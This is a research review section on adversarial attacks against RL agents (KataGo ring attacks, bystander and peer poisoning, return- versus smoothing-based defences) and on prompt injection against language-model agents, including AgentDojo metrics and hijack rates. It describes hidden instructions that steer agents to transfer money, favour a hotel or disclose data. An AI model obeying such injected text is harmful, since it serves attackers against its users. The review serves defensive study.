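### Trying to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This defended against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against one version, but not against adversaries that had trained on the improved versions.

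Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training, in each of which a new adversary attacked KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat it. The other was a Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and with *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI. All the attacks in the table capture a ring.

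| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
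| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries with different amounts of training, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't show that KataGo got worse. The defences do make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round victim in 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

The nine-round victim could beat all nine adversaries it had trained against but still often lost to the next one, although the differences between the adversaries' rings look minor to people. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a person who identifies as KataGo's developer suggests this happens because ring positions rarely come up in self-play and vary enormously in the size of the ring, what is inside it and which outside groups are threatening it. In this account, what KataGo learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough to rings, and each adversary finds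 only one or two of the resulting gaps, so closing those leaves many others.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. According to the same comment, the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the repetition rule changes. The rule rarely matters in normal play, so the network may have learned to ignore it.

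### What separates an attack from strong play?

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so every opponent wants to lower the victim's return. Strong players and attackers both exploit mistakes, so exploiting mistakes doesn't distinguish an attack from ordinary play. Perfect play guarantees at least a certain result, called the value of the game, against any opponent, so anyone who holds the victim below that value has profited from a mistake.

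An attack could be defined as play learned by training against one fixed victim, but this definition seems both too narrow and too broad. It is easy to check, and it describes the robot experiments well. The adversarial blocker was rewarded for winning, much like an ordinary player, but its opponent never changed, so it could settle on a trick that might fail against a different runner. However, the Go adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. It would be strange to say that it was attacking KataGo but not them. The definition would also cover a chess player who spends a month studying one rival's games, since that is more or less training against a fixed victim.

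Wang and colleagues look instead for an adversary that loses to weaker players. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. They want to exclude simply training KataGo for longer, which would also produce a program that beats KataGo. Their test doesn't require guessing at motives, and it picks out mistakes that weaker players wouldn't make. But it measures a player's whole range of ability, not just what the player did in one game. The Go expert used the same trick as the adversary, and presumably he doesn't lose to amateurs. An attacker could also build a program that plays ordinary Go against people and switches to the ring attack against KataGo. It would make the same moves against KataGo as the original adversary but would no longer lose to amateurs. Circular rankings can also occur without an attack, as in rock-paper-scissors.

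The remaining criterion is intent, which the working definition already uses and which covers attacks that fail or that a strong player carries out. Intent alone could make every opponent an attacker, because wanting to win means intending to lower the victim's return. The baseline ν₀, the agent's loop as its developers set it up, helps to exclude ordinary competition. Developers build a Go program to face people who are trying to win, so such play is already part of ν₀.

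It's still hard to say where ordinary competition stops. One test is to imagine replacing the victim with an equally strong player without the weakness. An ordinary opponent would play much as before, but someone relying on the ring attack would have to give it up, because it only makes sense if the victim misjudges rings. So it seems best to call play an attack when the person behind it intends to cause a particular kind of misbehaviour in this victim. Training against a fixed victim and losing to weaker players are then quite good evidence of that intent. This definition also makes the chess player with a trap prepared for one rival an attacker, but that seems tolerable, since calling someone an attacker here doesn't imply wrongdoing.

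### An opponent that reads the victim's network

The adversary in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* makes only legal moves, but it has information that no ordinary opponent has. It plays simulated football against a victim, and at each step it sees some of the victim's internal numbers: the probabilities of the victim's next actions, its estimate of how well it is doing, or its last layer of activations. The victim's estimate is useful because the adversary has to learn to estimate its own prospects, and in a game that is close to zero-sum, these are roughly the victim's estimate with the sign reversed.

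The researchers attacked 20 victims for 50 million steps each. Adversaries that could see the victim's activations did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary adversaries did after 50 million, and they finished with better scores. This attack degrades performance, since the adversary's reward is roughly the negative of the victim's.

The victim computes these numbers from the game state, which the adversary can also see. With unlimited training, an ordinary adversary could in principle work out how the victim responds to each state, so the main benefit of access is probably faster learning. That matters most to developers, who already have access. But when the researchers used a similar adversary as a training partner for a simulated running robot, the robot did not become clearly more robust than it did when trained with an ordinary adversary.

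### Teammates and bystanders

Teammates share a goal, so an agent's attempt to make its own team fail can't be explained as playing to win. Suppose three courier robots carry a heavy crate and an attacker controls one of them. If that robot lets go on a slope, the other two may drop the crate even though their sensors and networks are working properly.

Some attacks on observations work partly this way. Andam and colleagues change what a few members of a team see. The other members get accurate observations, but they must respond to teammates who are acting on false ones.

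These attacks can succeed even when the victim makes no mistake. For example, a perfect driver can't always avoid a car that swerves into its lane. *Adversarial Policies* covers only zero-sum games for this reason, noting that even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems*, attack through bystanders, which are neither opponents nor teammates. The attacker adds these neutral agents to the environment and trains them to cause trouble without taking part in the victim's task. In one of the paper's examples, a company wants a rival brand's self-driving cars to crash.

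A bystander usually can't see the victim's rewards, so the attacker can't train it on those rewards with the sign reversed. Peng and colleagues instead reward the bystanders for two signs of failure they can observe, damage to the victim and delay to its task. The bystanders also see only part of the environment, so a second network estimates this reward from their sequence of observations.

The attack reduced victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II. In a driving simulator, the reductions were 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. In a separate comparison, the estimated reward caused a larger drop than a more conventional reward in four of five tasks and the same drop in the fifth.

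Win rates alone don't show how the bystanders made the victims fail. They may have confused the victims, as the fallen blocker did, or just got in the way. Masking the victims' view of the bystanders would help to distinguish the two. Both are attacks under the working definition, because someone trained the bystanders to make the victims fail. The test of whether an agent loses to weaker players doesn't apply here, since bystanders don't compete with anyone.

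### Forcing a policy through a peer

All of these agents lower the victim's performance. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses another agent to force a specific policy on the victim. The attacker controls the victim's peer during training and changes its behavior so that the target policy π† becomes the victim's best response. Reward poisoning can also force a target policy, but this attack doesn't change the reward function.

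In the paper's smallest example, the courier is the victim. Each morning a van goes to the north or the south depot. The courier earns 1 if it goes to the same depot as the van, 0 if it goes to the other one, and 0.6 if it stays at home. The van normally goes north, so the courier would learn to go north. An attacker who controls the van wants the courier to stay at home.

If the van goes north 55% of the time, the courier earns an average of 0.55 by going north and 0.45 by going south. Staying at home earns 0.6, so it is now the best choice by 0.05. If staying at home earned only 0.4, the attack would be impossible, because the van always goes to one of the depots at least half the time and the courier can average at least 0.5 by choosing that depot. An attacker who could rewrite the courier's rewards could still make staying at home the best choice.

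In general, let π_p be the peer's policy under attack, π_p⁰ its normal policy, and ρ(π_p, π) the victim's expected return when the peer follows π_p and the victim follows π. The attacker's problem is:

minimise Cost(π_p, π_p⁰), subject to ρ(π_p, π†) ≥ ρ(π_p, π) + ε

The condition has to hold for every deterministic policy π that differs from π† in some state that π† visits. The cost measures how far the peer departs from its normal behaviour, so an attack with a lower cost is also less noticeable. The margin ε allows for a victim that learns only an approximately optimal policy. In the van example, the cost is |0.55 − 1| + |0.45 − 0| = 0.9, the lowest possible with a margin of 0.05.

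Checking a proposed attack is often manageable. One of the paper's test tasks has nine states and two actions, so π† has 511 alternatives. If the victim keeps returning to every state, the attacker only has to check the nine alternatives that differ from π† in one state.

Finding an attack is much harder. The paper proves that even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is hard because the peer's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards in each state and how often the victim reaches that state, and the conditions contain products of these two effects. If the peer can't affect which state comes next, and the victim visits every state, the problem is easy to solve. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an attack on a particular victim may still be easy to find.

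The paper's search method holds the visit frequencies fixed to make the problem easier, slightly improves the peer's policy, recalculates the frequencies and repeats. In one test, the victim manages a warehouse and the attacker controls customer demand, which is normally random. The target policy is to restock to seven items whenever there are fewer. The method found attacks that took less effort than those found by simpler alternatives. Attacks took more effort, or the search found none, when the victim learned less exactly or the attacker controlled the peer only some of the time.

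The victim in these attacks isn't confused, unlike the runner or KataGo. Staying at home is the courier's best choice while the van behaves as it does. The harm comes later, if the developers freeze the courier's policy and the van goes back to driving north every morning. The courier then keeps earning 0.6 at home when it could earn 1 at the north depot.

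## Do defences against one intent protect against the other?

A defence that protects the victim's return may do little to stop an attacker from forcing a policy, because the attacker can often choose one that barely lowers that return. A defence that keeps false observations from changing the victim's actions should help against both kinds of attack. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments by Yamabe and colleagues, in which agents trained to withstand attacks on their return were often nearly as easy to steer as undefended ones.

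### What to measure

Write J(π; R) for the expected return of policy π under the reward function R. Against performance degradation, the developer needs to know the lost return:

lost return = J(π; R) − J(π∘ν; R)

Against coercion, the developer needs to know how far the attacker got. Let R† be a reward function that is highest when the victim does what the attacker wants. Then

attacker's gain = J(π∘ν; R†) − J(π; R†)

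If R† = −R, the attacker's gain equals the lost return, so degradation is a special case. For other choices of R†, the attacker's gain and the lost return can differ a lot. For example, the shop owner's attack can fully succeed while lowering the courier's return by only 1 point. When BIA, the imitation attack, made a half-trained Ant robot run faster, the robot's return rose, so a test based on return would have recorded an improvement.

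The subtraction in the second formula matters because the raw score can make an attack look more successful than it was. In Yamabe and colleagues' tests, one defended robot arm collected 1,559 points for closing a faucet under the strongest attack, only 306 more than the 1,253 it collected under random noise.

The divergence D(π∘ν, π†) is the better measure if the attacker cares about the exact behaviour. If only the outcome matters, D can make a successful attack look like a failure, for example when the courier reaches the shop by a different lane.

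### Weak attacks make defences look strong

A test shows only what one attack achieved, and the best possible attack may achieve much more:

gain under the tested attack ≤ max over ν in N of the gain under ν

Yamabe and colleagues used a defence called PA-ATLA to train a robot arm to open a window, then tried to make it close the window. The step-by-step gradient attack scored 483 points on the attacker's task, while a trained attack scored 4,041, so someone who had run only the gradient attack would have concluded that the defence worked.

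A single trained attack is not enough to test a defence. Against a PA-ATLA arm in the faucet-closing test, BIA scored 1,746 points and SA-RL 4,012. Yamabe and colleagues therefore run six attacks and report the most successful.

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) used a much weaker test in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*. They defended a simulated car by passing each observation through three filters and averaging the results. One filter adds random noise, one rebuilds the observation with a network trained on clean data, and one keeps only the main patterns of variation in that data. In a highway scenario, the gradient sign attack cut the average reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. With the filters, the reward under attack was 18.38 and the collision rate was 0.09.

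However, the attacker in this test computes the gradient through the driving network alone, as if the filters weren't there. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation and also plan more than one step ahead. The test also measures only reward and collisions, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could make the car take the wrong exit without crashing.

An earlier defence, defensive distillation, had the same problem. It trains a second network to imitate the output probabilities of the first, which gives the second network smoother boundaries between decisions. Its inventors proposed it as a universal defence, but Schott and colleagues note that it still leaves networks open to effective attacks, including some that don't use gradients.

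### Defences built around return

**Adversarial training** exposes the victim to attacks while it learns. ATLA, the version from the 2021 paper on learned optimal adversaries, alternates between training an SA-RL adversary to minimise the current victim's return and training the victim to do well against that adversary. PA-ATLA does the same but uses PA-AD instead of SA-RL.

The developers assume that the attacker wants low returns. Early in the courier's training, the adversary will look for readings that lead to the ditch, because they reduce the return most. Diverting the courier past the shop becomes the adversary's best option only after the courier can withstand those readings, and even then it lowers the return by only 1 point. If another road also earned 10, the adversary would gain nothing by sending the courier down it, so the courier might never practise resisting that diversion.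 A developer could train against a coercive adversary instead, but would have to guess the attacker's target policy, π†.

**Regret and worst-case methods** also use return, but don't require training a full adversary. RAD trains the victim to minimise regret, defined here as the difference between its value without an attack and its value under attack. WocaR estimates the lowest return an attacker could cause and trains the victim to raise it. It also makes the victim's actions less sensitive to false observations, mainly in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce return. At a fork with only the direct road and the shop road, a wrong turn loses 1 point, so WocaR would put little weight on protecting the victim's choice there.

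Certificates are proofs that the victim's return will stay above some level under every attack within the budget. Their advantage is that they don't depend on the quality of a test attack. But if a developer proves that the courier's expected return can't fall below 9.5, an attacker can still change where it goes. Sending the courier into the ditch with probability q and past the shop with probability p leaves it with a return of 10 − 10q − p, so the certificate limits ditch trips to 5% and shop trips to 50%. If the certified level were 9, the attacker could send the courier past the shop every time.

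A certificate on return limits coercion only to the extent that the coercion reduces the victim's return. A proof that no permitted observation changes the victim's action in any state it reaches would protect against both intents, but this is much harder to prove for a useful policy.

Reward can also mislead a defender after deployment. Yamabe and colleagues describe a method by Liu and colleagues that keeps several robust policies ready and switches to whichever earned the most reward in recent episodes under attack. This covers more than one kind of attacker, but it depends on the attack affecting the rewards. Safety shields, which Schott and colleagues describe as blocking unsafe actions and substituting safe ones, have a similar gap. A shield could keep the courier out of the ditch, but it would not block the shop road, because taking that road is not unsafe.

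### Smoothing the policy

A fourth family of defences ignores rewards when it considers the attack. SA-PPO, from the 2020 paper that introduced the state-adversarial framework, adds a penalty to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each state, the penalty is

max over ŝ in B(s) of KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ))

The penalty is the largest change in the victim's action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause. Suppose the courier normally takes the direct road with probability 0.9 and the shop road with probability 0.1. If the worst false reading makes the two roads equally likely, the penalty is 0.37. If training reduces the effect of that reading so that the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty drops to 0.04.

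Developers who use smoothing have to assume a limit on the size of the false change, but they don't have to assume what the attacker wants. However, smoothing also makes the victim respond less to real changes. If a barrier across the road alters the courier's observation by less than ε, a smoothed courier must act almost as if the barrier weren't there. In the extreme case, a policy that ignores its observations completely is immune to observation attacks but probably useless.

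### The direct comparison

Yamabe and colleagues tested these defences, apart from certificates, on the five pairs of opposite robot-arm tasks used to test BIA. They also tested their own method, time-discounted robust training (TDRT), a variation on SA-PPO. The table shows the reward on the *attacker's* task under the most successful of the six attacks, so lower is better for the defender. In the "close window" row, for instance, the victim had trained to open the window.

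| Attacker's task | No defence | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAD | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Open window | 566 | 586 | 671 | 501 | 295 | 272 | 254 |
| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open drawer | 1,607 | 1,158 | 954 | 736 | 579 | 403 | 378 |
| Close faucet | 3,409 | 4,108 | 4,012 | 2,235 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
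| Open faucet | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,832 | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Press handle | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,318 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 4,067 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 534 | 512 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 | 30 |
| Lock door | 2,043 | 1,020 | 992 | 712 | 562 | 482 | 487 |
| Unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 | 712 |

In a few cells, the paper's summary gives a lower figure than its full results, and the table above uses the higher one. By far the largest difference is for TDRT in the handle-pressing test, where the summary gives 1,928 but the full results list 4,067 under SA-RL.

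On closing the window, ATLA reduced the attacker's reward by only 5%, while SA-PPO reduced it by 89%. In both faucet tests, the attacker did better against ATLA than against no defence. ATLA's return-based training did cut the attacker's reward by almost 90% on pulling the handle and by half on locking the door. Opening the window and the drawer are poor tests of a defence, since the attacks mostly failed even without one.

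WocaR uses return to decide where to smooth. It protected nearly as well as SA-PPO on the window task but gave no protection on the drawer-closing task. This fits the idea that smoothing provides most of the protection against coercion, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of using return.

These results refute the general claim that protecting return protects against coercion, but they don't show how often the protection fails outside these simulated tasks. The comparison also didn't include a degradation attack on the same arms, so some of the ATLA victims may not have been robust to any attack. Yamabe and colleagues cite Korkmaz's finding that adversarial training was ineffective against attacks the developers hadn't anticipated, which supports their reading.

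Yamabe and colleagues picked the training settings that gave each victim the highest reward *without* an attack, so other settings might have made a given defence more robust. They also had to write their own version of RAD because its code wasn't public, which may have affected its ranking. The spread they report is over 50 episodes, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they retrained the victims. A 5% difference could easily be noise, but the gap between 4,270 and 485 is less likely to be.

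### Why smoothing limits the attacker's gain

Yamabe and colleagues also prove a bound on what an attacker can gain from a victim whose actions aren't very sensitive to false observations. Let Kₜ be the average KL divergence between π and π∘ν over the states that the *unattacked* victim reaches at step t. If the attacker's reward at any step is never larger than R̄ in size, then

(gain / (√2 · R̄))² ≤ Σₜ γᵗKₜ / (1 − γ)

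The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker's reward can change only if the victim visits different states or takes different actions. The gain is therefore at most 2R̄ times the total variation between the two distributions of state–action pairs.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits total variation to √(KL/2), so it's enough to limit the KL divergence between those distributions.
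3. The states at step t can differ only because of actions at earlier steps. The divergence between them is at most the sum of the earlier action divergences, K₀ + … + Kₜ₋₁.

Early actions count for more because K₀ appears in the limit for every later step, while K₁₀₀ appears only from step 101 onwards. If the courier takes a wrong turn at the first of 20 junctions, it may spend the whole trip on the wrong roads, whereas a wrong turn at the last junction affects only the end.

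The right-hand side doesn't contain R†, so the developer doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. The theorem allows any bounded R†, including −R, so the argument that early steps are important also applies to degradation, although Yamabe and colleagues describe this insight as unique to defending against coercion.

The theorem does not hold as the paper states it, because the paper defines the gain as a total discounted reward, while the proof uses a weighted average per step, which is (1 − γ) times the total. Suppose an attack raises the probability of a certain first action from 0.5 to 0.6, and that action earns the attacker 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.9, the total gain is 0.9. The left-hand side is about 0.41 and the right-hand side is 0.20, so the inequality fails. The inequality holds if "gain" means the average, or if (1 − γ)² replaces (1 − γ).

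Even in the corrected form, the bound is loose. For example, with γ = 0.9 and attacker's rewards between 0 and 1, if an attack shifts the victim's choice from 50–50 to 55–45 at every step, the bound on the average gain is about 1, which is the most the attacker could get. So the theorem gives a reason to expect smoothing to help, but it doesn't guarantee much about a particular robot. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that TDRT has no certified guarantee.

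### Smoothing early steps more than late ones

TDRT applies the early-step argument to training. The developer minimises

−J(π; R) + λ Σₜ γᵗ · max over ŝ in B(sₜ) of KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|ŝ))

where the sum runs over a sample of recorded steps and λ sets the strength of the penalty. SA-PPO has the same penalty without the factor γᵗ. Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so both methods use an upper bound that software can calculate from the network's weights. The developer also has to guess B(s), since the attacker's real budget is unknown.

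Relaxing the penalty on later steps is meant to let the victim react more precisely when it needs to. With γ = 0.99, the penalty at step 300 has only about 5% of its initial weight. The network doesn't receive the time as an input, so training in effect relaxes the smoothing in states that tend to occur late. This could be a poor choice if the attacker cares about the end of an episode, such as where the courier parks.

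In the ten robot-arm tests, victims trained with TDRT scored higher on their own tasks than SA-PPO victims when not under attack. The average improvement was 28.2%, but improvements ranged from 1.0% to 96.5%, with a median of about 13%. TDRT training took 4.5 hours on the window-closing test, compared with 3.8 for SA-PPO, 7.8 for ATLA and 2.2 with no defence.

The 96.5% improvement comes from the drawer-closing test, where TDRT didn't stop the attack. The attacker earned 4,860 points against TDRT, slightly more than against an undefended arm. SA-PPO held the attacker to 4 points, but the arm it defended earned only 2,156 on its own task of opening the drawer, compared with 4,714 for an undefended arm. This result appears in both the May 2025 preprint and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The paper nevertheless describes both smoothing methods as more robust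 "in all tasks".

Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't rescue TDRT here:

| λ | SA-PPO: own task | SA-PPO: attacker's task | TDRT: own task | TDRT: attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4,709 | 4,792 | 4,610 | 4,660 |
| 0.1 | 4,129 | 4,809 | 4,398 | 4,592 |
| 0.2 | 2,183 | 5 | 4,442 | 4,890 |
| 0.3 | 2,156 | 4 | 4,237 | 4,860 |
| 0.5 | 1,952 | 4 | 4,184 | 4,592 |

Neither method had a setting that stopped the attack and still let the arm perform its own task well. When λ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, SA-PPO went from giving no protection to giving nearly complete protection, but the arm's reward on its own task fell by almost half. This may be because the arm had stopped responding to much of what it observed, but the rewards alone can't confirm that.

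It also means that the 28.2% average isn't a comparison at equal robustness. The average improvement falls to 20.6% without the drawer-closing test, and to 18.9% without the handle-pressing test as well. The drawer-opening test better shows what time-discounting can do. With λ = 0.2, TDRT held the attacker to 394 points, and its victim earned 4,843 on its own task. SA-PPO needed λ = 0.3 to hold the attacker to a similar 403, and its victim earned 4,161.

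### Does smoothing also protect return?

If smoothing works by limiting changes to the victim's actions, it should also protect against performance degradation. Yamabe and colleagues tested this on three fully trained walking and running robots. The attacker's target policy came from training with the sign of the robot's reward flipped. The table shows the robots' own return, so higher is better:

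| Robot | Defence | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | None | 4,720 | 850 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,268 | 3,318 |
| Ant | TDRT | 4,612 | 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 3,680 | 160 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 2,963 | 2,826 |
| HalfCheetah | TDRT | 3,577 | 2,981 |
| Hopper | None | 3,290 | 820 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,198 | 1,579 |
| Hopper | TDRT | 3,214 | 1,345 |

Both methods protected much of the return on Ant and HalfCheetah, but Hopper still lost about half. SA-PPO lost less return than TDRT on all three robots, although TDRT did better without an attack.

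TDRT also limited the effect of attacks meant to make deliberately under-trained versions of these robots run *faster*. On Ant, the strongest attack raised the return by 1,654 without a defence and by 481 with TDRT. On Hopper, the increase fell from 1,793 to 880.

The protection is partial, though, and covers only the range of false observations that the developers trained for. In the small grid world with image observations, where the attackers wanted to raise the victim's reward, PA-AD reached 0.58 against TDRT, compared with 0.92 against an undefended victim. An attack such as SHIFT, which replaces the scene instead of slightly changing the pixels, falls outside the trained range, so a policy that is smooth in this sense can still react strongly to it.

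## Do the two intents carry over to language-model agents?

Attackers can pursue either intent against a language-model agent, and some benchmarks now measure the two separately. Smoothing the agent's policy is harder to justify than smoothing a robot's, however. A small change in a robot's sensor readings usually shouldn't change what it does, but one added word can change what a language-model agent ought to do.

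### The channels of a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network that generates text. It becomes an agent when developers let it call tools, such as programs that search the web, send email or transfer money. Suppose the courier company uses one as a dispatcher that reads customers' emails and a traffic website, then calls a tool to send the robot a route.

Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this is how OpenAI's models learn to reason before they answer. The channels correspond roughly as follows:

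| Channel | In a language-model agent | How someone could interfere with the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The text the model reads: instructions, documents and tool outputs | Hide instructions on the traffic website |
| Actions | The text it writes and the tools it calls | Change the route between the model and the tool |
| Rewards | Scores based on human preferences, or on a program that checks answers | Mislabel which answers people prefer |
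| Dynamics | What the tools do, and how files and accounts change | Replace the mapping tool with one that works differently |
| Other agents | Agents that share a workspace or send messages | Send a misleading message from another company's agent |
| Parameters | The model's weights | Edit the weights before deployment |

Two of these channels are hard to separate, because another agent's message is also text that the model reads. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, which it had filled with instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never followed them, though it still interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

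### Where the comparison strains

The robot courier has one reward function, but the dispatcher may have learned from several kinds of reward, and each user then gives it a different task. Researchers therefore usually measure a language-model agent's performance by the share of tasks it completes rather than by return.

A target policy π† is also harder to write down. The dispatcher can word the same route in thousands of ways, so in practice attackers choose an outcome, such as a route that passes the shop, and accept any text that produces it. This is closer to luring a robot to a chosen state than to making it copy a policy step by step.

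The biggest difference is that new text often *should* change the agent's behaviour. If a customer writes that the front gate is locked, the dispatcher should send the robot to the back. Even third-party instructions may be useful, and *AgentDyn*, a benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), deliberately includes helpful ones. An agent that ignored all third-party instructions would be hard to hijack but would fail some legitimate tasks.

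The model has a fault if the agent gives some text more authority than its source should have. A change in behaviour alone doesn't show this. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. The developer can't solve this by limiting the size of the input change, as ε does, because a short sentence from a stranger may look exactly like one from the user.

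### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into the text a model reads, to change what the model does. OpenAI distinguishes direct injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, in which the instructions are in third-party content such as a web page. Both attack the model's observations at test time.

An attacker could have either intent against a language-model agent. The shop owner could hide text on the traffic website that makes the dispatcher choose the shop road, while a rival courier company might only want the dispatcher to stop working.

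Some injections barely affect what the user sees. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains instructions to always select that hotel. The agent uses only the tools it was supposed to, and the user gets a recommendation. As with the shop road, the loss may be small even though the attacker completely controls the choice.

### How AgentDojo separates the two intents

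AgentDojo is a set of simulated applications for email and calendars, workplace chat, travel booking and banking. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 test cases. Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker's task, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 cases in a later version.

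Ordinary code checks the results by inspecting the application's state, such as whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using another language model as a judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

For case i, let uᵢ be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢ be 1 if it achieves the attacker's goal. Over n cases, the two main measures are:

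- Targeted attack success rate = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- Utility under attack = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n

The first measures coercion. The second, compared with utility when there is no attack, measures performance degradation. Any single run has one of four results:

| What the dispatcher does | User's task | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hidden text and sends the best route | Completed | Not met |
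| Delivers the parcel by way of the shop | Completed | Met |
| Sends the robot to the shop and forgets the parcel | Failed | Met |
| Stops working when it finds the hidden text | Failed | Not met |

Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack a little more strictly, requiring the agent to complete the user's task "without any adversarial side effects". Read literally, this definition would make the second row a failure, so successful coercion would automatically lower utility. Checking only whether the agent did what the user asked is more useful for separating the two intents.

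Papers on language-model agents sometimes report 1 minus utility under attack as the "untargeted attack success rate". This rate includes tasks the agent would have failed without an attack. If an agent normally completes 66% of tasks, an injection that has no effect still gets an untargeted success rate of 34%. The loss in utility is a better measure, for the same reason that lost return is a better measure for a robot.

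AgentDojo's results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. The models of that time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and most lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. One attacker's task, to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information, never succeeded because the agent often did only one of the two. AgentDojo also runs the attacker's tasks alone, as ordinary user requests, which helps show whether the agent could do them.

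One defence made the agent choose its tools before reading any untrusted text, which cut the targeted success rate to 7.5%. An agent that had chosen only a tool for reading email, for example, couldn't then send any. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's. The dispatcher has this problem because it uses the same tool to send the robot down either road.

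Another defence used a detector that stopped the agent whenever it found a suspected injection. This can prevent coercion while making degradation easier, because an attacker who only wants the task to fail can write something that sets off the detector. Agents still lost 15% to 20% of their utility under attack with every defence.

### Agents that resist hijacking but fail at the task

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, gives a clearer example of the two measures coming apart. The figures below come from a language model that judged each run:

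| Victim | Runs hijacked | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 77.5% | 62.6% | 14.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% | 22.4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was about four times harder to hijack than GPT-4o-mini but lost more utility. Most of that loss must come from runs in which the attacker didn't succeed, assuming that both averages cover the same mix of tasks. If Haiku failed the user's task in every hijacked run, those runs would account for 8.4 points at most, which leaves at least 14 points for the others. In those other runs, the agent may have refused to continue or lost track of what it was doing, but we can't tell which from these figures.

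The size of the loss depends on how the results are checked, though. When executable tests checked them instead, GPT-4o-mini's utility fell by only 5.8 points, from 37.5% to 31.7%.

In AgentDojo tests, *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that attacks generally also lowered utility, but two attacks with similar success rates could differ by 11.4 points in remaining utility.

### Recent results from developers and competitions

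System cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, mostly report how often attackers achieve their goal. In many, the attacker now gets several attempts, which serve as a kind of attack budget. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this late-2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

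If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and over 99% within 100. The lower figure of 63% suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others, so repeating an attack helps less than this calculation implies. But 63% is still far above 4.7%, so a single-attempt rate can be very misleading when attackers can easily try again.

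By 2026, the rates for the best models were much lower. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds on benchmarks from the security firm Gray Swan. The first group comes from Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The second comes from OpenAI's card for Astra, and the third from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

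| Group | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 card, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
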